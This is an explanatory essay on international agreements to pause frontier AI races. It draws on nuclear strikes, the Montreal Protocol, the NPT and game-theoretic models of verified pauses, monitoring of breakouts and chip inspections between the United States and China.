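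Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Abecassis puts the figure at 11 per cent of those it could have reached. *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed it had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka was much more sceptical. Her 2013 analysis of inspectors' data found that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposed to be destroying centrifuges.

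Military threats had also made Iran's programme harder to attack before anyone bombed it. In 2009 Iran admitted that it was building an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, and told inspectors that threats of attack had led it to do so.

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

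The attacks also made it harder to know what Iran had left. Inspectors estimated that just before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and in November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, acknowledged serious damage but said his country would not give up enrichment, which had become a matter of national pride.

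All three attacks left the target government willing to continue its nuclear programme, and after Osirak and the 2025 strikes outsiders knew less about that programme. A similar loss of information would be a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on states being able to see a rival's AI project. These cases do not prove that attacks always strengthen a government's determination, because Iraq might eventually have started a weapons programme anyway and Iran was enriching uranium long before 2025.

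### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI programme is in some ways harder to stop than a nuclear one. Unlike Iran's enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied, and a developer can keep copies at several sites. An attack on a data centre therefore destroys computing power and perhaps some recent progress, but the model and the methods survive.

Suppose a laboratory is halfway through a 100-day training run on 100,000 chips, split equally among five sites, when an attack destroys two of the sites. If the laboratory has saved its work and the remaining sites can carry on together, it finishes in another 83 days instead of 50, a delay of 33 days. An attack would have to destroy about 90 per cent of the chips to delay the run by more than a year, and even then the laboratory might find replacements sooner.

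An AI programme is, however, vulnerable to the loss of its chips. Iraq could turn to another technical route after Osirak, but frontier research has no obvious substitute for advanced chips, and China would struggle to replace a large number quickly. A delay of a few months may also matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme that takes ten years, because the leader in Gan's model is only six months ahead.

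The targets differ too, because data centres that train models may also serve banks or hospitals, so an attack could harm people far from the laboratory. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but both the United States and China do, so the nuclear cases probably understate the danger of escalation between the United States and China.

### A pause or a postponement

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a temporary measure. They hope it would hold off destabilising projects for some years while states moved to a system with better verification. But each attack might cause a shorter delay than the last as the rival learned to hide and protect its work. If the first attack delayed the rival by 24 months and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total delay would never exceed 48 months, however many attacks there were.

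Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances rather than try to win or slow the race. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader and, as in the Leuven model, more reason to join a mutual pause.

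A threat of force alone is thus more likely to postpone a race than to end it. The target has a strong reason to continue in secret, and the attacker must stay able and willing to strike for as long as it wants the pause to last. The threat could be more effective if it backed an agreement that both states preferred to a race, because inspections would raise the chance of detecting a breach and each state would gain something by complying. Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium under the 2015 nuclear agreement in exchange for relief from sanctions, and inspectors could check that it had done so. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

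## Payments, shared technology and trade penalties for states that stay out

Sanctions relief gave Iran a reason for restraint that force alone could not. Some treaties use trade penalties, money or technology to make joining worth more than staying out. The most successful of these is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosols and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Every country benefits from the ozone layer, even one that does nothing to protect it, so each had a reason to let others pay. A country that stayed out could also have taken over the CFC business of those that stopped, which economists call leakage.

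Since 1 January 1990, the Montreal Protocol has required members to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members, according to UNEP's *Article 4*. The original text, also published by UNEP, planned a similar ban on products containing those chemicals. Members could exempt a non-member that kept to the same limits, so any country could escape the penalty by changing its conduct, which China cannot do under the American chip controls.

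In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members added a reward, the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones' costs of complying. Its budget rose from $160 million for 1991–1993, according to the fund, to just under $1 billion for 2024–2026, according to IISD. The fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries by June 2026, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. India had been planning to make more CFCs and at first resisted joining the protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined in 1992, after the fund was created.

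The economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if countries want to join it and stay in it without a higher authority compelling them. In 1994 he showed that a treaty with no outside penalty tends to attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway. The Montreal Protocol escaped this limit, and in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett gives much of the credit to its ban on trade with non-members. The threat was enough, and members never had to impose the ban. Outsiders believed the threat because imposing the ban would have been in members' own interest, since it would also have protected them from leakage, the shift of production to non-members.

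### A tipping point among 101 countries

Suppose there are 101 identical countries, and each gains 1 unit from trading the affected products with each partner. Joining the treaty costs a country 20 units more than it gains from its own cuts. Members and outsiders do not trade these products with each other. If *z* of the other 100 countries have joined, joining is worth *z* − 20 and staying out is worth 100 − *z*.

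| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 |

Each remaining country does better to join once more than 60 others have, while members do better to leave if fewer than 60 have joined. Universal membership and no membership are therefore both equilibria, which makes this a trust game with many players. Without the trade ban, joining would cost a country 20 units however many others had joined, so none would join. If a fund paid half the cost of joining, the tipping point would fall from 60 to 55.

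The treaty still needs a way to reach the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so early members did not have to bear the cost while most of the market stayed outside.

A tipping point exists only if the trade at stake is worth more than what a country loses through restraint. If a country lost 120 units by joining, it would gain from joining only if more than 110 others had already joined, and there are only 100.

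### Why ozone was easier than AI

CFCs had substitutes, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell those substitutes. As Barrett points out, the treaty opened a market for the new chemicals by closing the market for CFCs. Replacing CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths it prevented, and ozone loss harmed every country.

A government that stops frontier AI research gives up the military advantage it hoped to gain, and no substitute offers the same advantage. Trade restrictions would also matter less than they did under the Montreal Protocol. A country outside that treaty would have profited partly by exporting, but a state can use a military AI system without selling it. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to buy AI services from a holdout, and probably would, because their own companies would otherwise lose customers to laboratories that had not stopped. But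 such a ban would remove only the holdout's commercial gain.

Barrett adds that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a substantial change, all at the same time. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change attracted China and India by requiring no cuts from them. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by negotiating a looser target or missing the next one too. An AI treaty could likewise get every government's signature by requiring only safety tests that laboratories already run.

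### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers a technology whose military value is closer to that of AI. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate disarmament.

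*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that the offer of civilian technology was essential to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop weapons technology from spreading. Other countries, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, refused to accept a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them unless they got something in return. The superpowers then revised the draft treaty to guarantee the sharing of civilian technology. Dane Swango disputes that this was the bargain, noting that the United States had not committed itself to helping members and still shared technology with some non-members.

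Security guarantees also mattered, though most came from alliances outside the treaty. Japan and West Germany could do without a bomb more easily because the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea gave up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, according to Stafford and Trager, and nine have them.

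India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. All four saw nuclear weapons as protection against a dangerous enemy, and the treaty's offer of help with civilian reactors could not replace that protection. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up frontier AI in exchange for security promises would have good reason to ask who would enforce them.

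### Why shared technology can work better than cash

In the pause-or-race table, suppose A has paused and offers B money to join it. B gets 4 by racing alone and 3 by pausing, so A has to pay more than 1. If A pays 1.2, it is left with 1.8, which is less than the 2 it would get by repealing its ban and racing. Sharing technology can leave A with more, because a discovery may be worth more to the recipient than the giver loses by sharing it. If sharing a discovery lowers A's payoff by 0.5 and raises B's by 1.2, A keeps 2.5.

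Stafford and Trager identify a second advantage, which concerns whether the leader will keep paying. In their model, two states accumulate discoveries through research, which costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Each ordinary discovery brings a benefit in every later period. The leader keeps the whole benefit until the other state has the discovery too, after which they split it equally. Any new discovery at the frontier might turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other.

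Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so its lead stays the same size. The follower learns as fast, on average, as it would have through its own work, without paying for research or causing accidents. But it gives up the chance to reach transformative AI first. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

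Cash payments lack the stability of shared technology. A follower that lives on payments learns nothing, so it would eventually fall too far behind to resume the race, and the leader would stop paying. Foreseeing this, the follower would resume its research just before that point. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so neither state agrees to the deal at all. A single large payment is no better, because the follower can keep the money and race. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to threaten to resume the race.

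Cash payments work under some of the model's assumptions, including some under which technology sharing fails. They are most likely to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away.

### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state doing research has a 40 per cent chance each period of making an ordinary discovery, which is worth 0.9 units a period. Each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. After a transformative discovery, the winner gains 1 unit a period and the loser loses 4.

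| Leader's advantage | Follower accepts the bargain? | Leader keeps sharing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

The leader and follower can reach a bargain only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to agree to stop. A leader three discoveries ahead is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries than share them, even though the follower will then race. The effect appears when ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant follower keeps doing research. If ordinary AI is worth little, a follower that falls far behind gives up without a bargain, and if it is worth too much, the two sides cannot reach a bargain at any gap.

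Lower stakes can make agreement harder. If the loser's loss falls from 4 units to 1, the follower accepts an agreement however large or small the gap between them, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears a race enough to pay to avoid one.

Nobody can say how many "discoveries" separate the United States from China, so the model cannot show whether the gap between them is in the right range. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could avoid counting discoveries by having the leading state hand over all its research up to a certain date.

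The larger limitation is that the leader never stops. The follower accepts certain defeat in the race in return for a share of ordinary AI. That would suit a government that wants one state racing instead of two, but not one that thinks nobody should build superintelligence. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. If the leader also stopped, it would soon have nothing left to share. A leader that was six months ahead and handed over one month's discoveries each month would run out in six months.

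The leader could make defeat easier to accept by promising to share its gains. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to distribute extraordinary profits from AI more widely. A similar promise between states would reduce the winner's advantage, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. But the winner would have to keep its promise only after it had become strong enough to ignore it. Patell and Guest found the same problem with assurances of restraint.

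### Bargains without perfect monitoring

Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one state cannot see what the other is doing. In one version, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Openly using its findings would expose the research, as would an accident. The follower sometimes still gains by cheating, and in those cases the leader refuses to share. But if transformative AI is many periods away, or accidents are likely or damaging, the follower does better to accept free technology than to pay for secret research.

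In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries. The states can then agree that the leader will hand over one discovery every few periods, regardless of how many it has made. This can work, but bad luck can also end the agreement, because a leader that makes no progress for a while may have nothing new to hand over, and the follower cannot tell that from cheating.

Each version hides only one state's conduct, so neither shows that a bargain would survive if neither state could see what the other was doing. Stafford and Trager accept that states will often need to detect large-scale cheating, which would require inspections or good intelligence. They find that an agreement may survive small breaches.

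### When to reward a rival and when to punish it

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a race among teams that tend to copy whoever does best. A careless team works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability *r*.

Two careless teams finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones and keep the prize with probability 1 − *r*, so both do better by being careless when *s*(1 − *r*) is above 1. Carelessness can spread even when it leaves both worse off, because a careless team always beats a careful one. Against one rival of each kind, a careless team wins one prize outright and half of another, while a careful team wins only half a prize. Carelessness therefore tends to spread whenever 3*s*(1 − *r*) is above 1. If careless teams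 are 1.5 times as fast, two careless teams do better than two careful ones when *r* is below 33 per cent, and carefulness prevails without intervention when *r* is above 78 per cent. Between those figures, teams would be better off if all were careful, but they tend to become careless.

In this model, a careful team rewards another careful team by slowing itself down to speed the other up. This helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 3 units of speed and the giver loses 1.5, a rewarding team can compete with careless ones once *r* exceeds 44 per cent instead of 78. But few teams keep giving rewards, because teams that accept help without returning it do even better.

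Punishment means slowing a careless rival, which also slows the punisher somewhat. It reduces carelessness over a wider range of conditions than rewards do, even when it slows both teams equally. But strong punishment also suppresses fast development when the risk is low and speed would be better for the teams. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the danger is unknown, and that punishment is stronger once the danger is known to be high. The case against punishment is weaker for superintelligence, because the model assumes that a disaster harms only the team that caused it.

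*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that can promise to be careful and are punished only if they break that promise. Teams willing to promise are careful only if their rival promises too. This arrangement produces more safety than punishment alone under conditions where teams drift towards carelessness, and it doesn't penalise teams that openly choose speed when the risk is low.

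The pause-or-race table can also show this arrangement. Suppose A will pause only if B signs an agreement, and a signatory that cheats faces an expected penalty of 1.5.

| B's choice | B's payoff if A's pause depends on B signing | B's payoff if A has already paused unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and pause | 3 | 3 |
| Sign and race | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Refuse and race | 2 | 4 |

A conditional pause needs no separate penalty for refusing, because refusing leads to a race. But if A has already halted, B does best by staying out. Barrett's trade penalties apply to countries that stay out as well as to members that cheat, because otherwise a country could avoid punishment by never joining.

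A conditional offer can still fail. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same, but they refused and it dropped the tax. At the Kyoto talks, European governments offered deeper emissions cuts on similar terms, and the others turned that down too.

These models are an uncertain guide to how governments behave. Stafford and Trager object that Han's approach replaces strategic choice with a process of natural selection, which seems a poor description of two states planning against each other. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises the wider literature for focusing on winner-takes-all races and leaving out their social setting. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a related model to their race experiment, it fitted best when differences in payoff only weakly influenced which strategies spread. Real incentives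 may therefore change behaviour less than the models predict.

### Whether sharing speeds up the next race

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Stafford and Trager cite several studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Countries that want a bomb may also be more eager to get reactors, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. After India's test, most suppliers began to require treaty membership for such help.

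AI may be harder to divide into civilian and military parts, since better training methods can serve both. By Gan's simple formula, in the earlier example of a six-month lead, a leader that halted and gave away half its lead would cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. The follower in that example already gets 80 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries without any agreement, so a leader can offer its discoveries in exchange for restraint only if it can first stop its rival from copying them.

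Some knowledge is safer to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which Trager co-wrote, judges each field by how far cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities or reveal sensitive information, and favours work on verification methods and shared protocols. Sharing safety research would also help in Gan's model, where a more careful follower greatly reduces the total risk. The nuclear record suggests that even safety technology can be difficult to share. *Keep your enemies safer* finds that states have only sometimes done so. Complex systems require scientists to work closely together, which makes it harder to teach the method without revealing secrets.

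A leader could instead let its rival use a finished model over the internet without explaining how it works. The leader could cut off access if the rival broke the agreement, but the rival would learn less about building its own systems. The rival's threat to resume racing would therefore fade, so the leader might eventually stop providing the service, just as it would stop paying cash.

### Paying states that threaten to race

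Paying a state to stop an activity can encourage others to take it up. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas produced in making a refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that they could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Eliminating the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

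Governments can bargain in the same way. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. The agreement broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then restarted its plutonium programme.

The Multilateral Fund limits this problem by paying the cost of replacing chemicals, which outsiders can estimate. A state that gave up frontier AI would mainly lose a chance at military and economic dominance, and it could demand almost any sum in return. Few states could credibly threaten to build superintelligence, so the number of claimants would at least be small. An agreement could also base payments on each country's computing power at a date before the talks began, so that no state gained by expanding its programme just to be paid to stop.

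### Shutting out a great power

Large states have sometimes given way to trade penalties. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But he gave up protection for only one industry, and Europe acted under rules that the United States had accepted and wanted to keep.

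Getting a government to join would take a much heavier penalty if it believes superintelligence will decide its survival. Barrett warns that trade restrictions become less credible as they become more severe, and that countries may see them as illegitimate and retaliate. China's restrictions on rare earths show how quickly it can retaliate.

Trade penalties also have less effect on a large country. In the example with 101 countries, suppose one has such a large home market that trade with each partner is worth only 0.2 units to it instead of 1. Even after all the others had joined, the 20 units of trade it would gain by joining would only offset the 20 units it would give up, so it would have no reason to join.

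Treaty members have often made exceptions for powerful outsiders. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual conditions, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) considers how similar trade provisions might draw the United States into a climate agreement, using the Basel Convention on hazardous waste as one of its examples. The convention generally bans trade in such waste with non-members but allows separate agreements with them. The United States has never ratified it and still trades waste with members under such agreements.

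## A verified pause between two leading powers

An agreement needs fewer exceptions for powerful outsiders if the most powerful states write it. Two detailed proposals start with the United States and China, which would each restrain their own developers and inspect the other's. One would halt AI progress immediately, perhaps for decades. The other would let AI improve for several more years, then pause development for about five years before resuming it.

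### The draft agreement for an immediate halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. The treaty would limit training runs based on how many computing operations they use.

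| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a tenth of the general threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill and about a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer seeking approval for a smaller run would have to show inspectors its code and data, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

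Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a 16-chip cluster would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could quickly train a prohibited model on unmonitored chips. It could perform 10²² operations in 18 days.

That would become a problem as training methods improved. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. After a little over four years at that rate, 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve now. The draft would therefore also ban research into better methods for general AI. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computing power would not last without this ban.

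They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft would therefore deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside. This is feasible for now because the supply chain is narrow. In a later post, MIRI notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits. States that joined could use the members' data centres for permitted work. If a state outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to disabling its hardware.

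Researchers might also move to a holdout. Members would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and anyone who went abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The threat of arrest has the same limited reach as a bounty. MIRI's proposal would also fund former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

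### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slower route called Plan A. It presents this recommendation as a story in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments pursue their own interests. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They let AI improve under a ceiling that they raise together, pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

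Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the inspections would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and then move them to licensed data centres where each side could audit the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

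Gan's equations give a similar result. Suppose a project started with 1.5 per cent of the leader's chips, got no more and used them all for research. It would take about 15 years to make the progress that a leader at full speed makes in 18 months. The project would progress faster if it could learn from others, and Plan A would help it do that by making AI research public. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because publication would stop a company from hiding a dangerous discovery.

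Readers discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether publication was wise. One argued that open research would probably produce a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted Chinese and American officials to watch each other's laboratories while keeping discoveries secret from everyone else. Another replied that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it secretly. If somebody found such a method, neither Plan A nor the MIRI draft could rely on counting chips.

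Plan A pauses for years instead of decades because its designers expect the agreement to collapse eventually. Hidden projects would advance, and better chips would make dangerous training easier to conceal. The safety work has to finish before the agreement fails. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the designers see a 5 to 20 per cent chance of something like Plan A happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

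### Gan's agreement game

Gan asks when two states would agree to a pause and when they would keep to it. These are separate questions, because a treaty strict enough to prevent cheating may be too burdensome for a government to accept.

His game covers one round of decisions during a pause planned to last 36 months. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, each state either pauses or attempts a breakout by secretly resuming research. If monitoring reveals the breakout within the response window, which is the time the other state has to discover it and respond before losing its position, that state can restart its own research. The table shows one state's payoffs before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

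| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **State advances** | 3.2, if the rival does not respond | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, a pause between the two powers is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are based on assumed values of 1 for a state's survival and 4 for strategic control. The states share control equally unless one completes a breakout and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the state that makes it. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the results illustrate how an agreement works and do not forecast how long one would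 last.

Now let *P* be the chance that the rival discovers a breakout in time. The rival would respond, because restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. A state that attempts a breakout therefore gets 1.0 if the rival discovers it in time and 3.2 if not, for an average of

3.2 − 2.2*P*.

Pausing is at least as good as breaking out when the expected payoff from breaking out is no more than 2.5. This requires the probability of discovery, *P*, to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The threshold is this low because an undiscovered breakout gains only 0.7 over a mutual pause, while a discovered one loses 1.5.

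Gan assumes that monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one discovery in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and this reaches 32 per cent when

*m* = 0.383 / *w*.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader would have 12 months to respond if the follower broke out. Deterring a breakout by the follower requires an *m* of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

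Monitoring reduces each state's payoff from the agreement by 27*m*, to 2.5 − 27*m*. A state will join only if this is at least the 1.0 it would get from a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The required *m* of 0.032 is below that maximum, so an agreement is possible. Monitoring at that level reduces each state's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64.

### What monitoring leaves unprotected

At this minimum level of monitoring, a state that attempted a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The agreement deters attempts by making them not worth the risk, so it would not stop a government that valued dominance more than Gan assumes or misjudged its chances. Reducing the success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. That would lower each state's payoff by 5.2 units, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. Even at the highest level of monitoring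 the two states would accept, a breakout would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. If a state expects its rival to cheat, complying is worth about 0.73 on average before monitoring costs, because the state has a 32 per cent chance of detecting the cheating in time to restart. Cheating too is worth 1.0. Monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. If both states sign and then cheat, each gets 0.14 after paying for monitoring, which is worse than if they had never signed.

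Gan notes that both states would prefer the cheapest level of monitoring that deters cheating. At that level, however, a state that is certain its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating, so any doubt would make cheating better. With the most monitoring the states would pay for, complying is better for a state that is more than about 36 per cent sure its rival will comply. Governments that distrust each other therefore have reason to buy more monitoring than the minimum.

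One objection is that no rational state could keep to a pause. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, each player cheats in that round because nobody can punish it later. Expecting this, players cheat in every earlier round too, so cooperation fails from the start, as it does with cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model. If nobody can check compliance, racing is always the dominant strategy.

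That is correct if nobody can check. With *P* at zero, a breakout is worth 3.2 and pausing is worth 2.5. But Gan's game has only one round and still has an equilibrium in which both states pause, because one state can discover the other's breakout and respond before the round ends. With enough monitoring, pausing is therefore an equilibrium even in the last round, so we can't reason backward from a certain breakout there to breakouts in earlier rounds. A fixed end date can even help. After month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that cheated could narrow the gap but could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

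### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower resumes research, the more chips it has and the less time it then needs to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement |
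|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more monitoring, because a discovery has to come sooner to be useful. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth once the window is shorter than 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months, which happens after month 18.9.

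If monitoring cost half as much, the states could afford twice as much of it, and a window of 3.4 months would be enough. Cooperation would then last until month 31.8, when the restart is too close for Gan's game to apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would need a window of 13.8 months. The window is only 12 months at the start, so the states would never agree.

If the leader took two months to restart research, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring. At half that cost, the two states could at least begin an agreement. Chip controls may therefore make a pause with China easier to enforce, even though China resents them.

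The window would stop shrinking if both countries stopped adding chips for research. Inspections could also lengthen it, because Gan assumes that a cheating follower secretly runs its whole research programme. If inspectors could limit the follower's secret research to 1.5 per cent of its chips, his simple formula would give a catch-up time at the start of about 26 months instead of 12, even if the follower kept learning from the leader's existing discoveries as quickly as before. This supports Plan A's use of inspected data centres, though the plan's five-year pause would still be much longer than 26 months.

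The two states could also extend the agreement by making cooperation safer. Gan considers a rule requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. He estimates this could reduce the risk during a mutual pause by about a third, which would keep the agreement going until month 25.5.

### What inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance. A state can use some of them, such as satellite surveillance, on its own. Others require access to the other country's sites or an agreement about its hardware.

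Computing power is the easiest thing to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judged that inspectors could already verify, or would soon be able to verify, such things as how much computing power a state has, roughly where it is, and how much of it is used to train new models rather than run finished ones.

Both proposals let people keep using existing AI, so inspectors must be able to distinguish training from ordinary use. In one method, a data centre gives inspectors a fixed copy of the model it says it is running. The same model should give the same answer to the same input, so inspectors can rerun a random sample of inputs and compare the answers. A large training run would use far more data or computing power than those answers could account for. *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute* proposes tapping the optical fibres that carry a data centre's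 traffic and sampling them at random, so the operator cannot predict which link inspectors will examine.

The equipment is not ready. In an early test by the firm Amodo Design, clearing the memory of one rack of machines took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes uncleared, enough to store dozens of copies of a trillion-parameter model. Plan A estimates that working systems could be ready within one or two years. It also estimates that the first hardware will cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

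If that is right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to attack the data centre or copy its methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examines this conflict between transparency and security. Gan counts only resources in the cost of monitoring, so he may overstate how much monitoring the two governments would accept.

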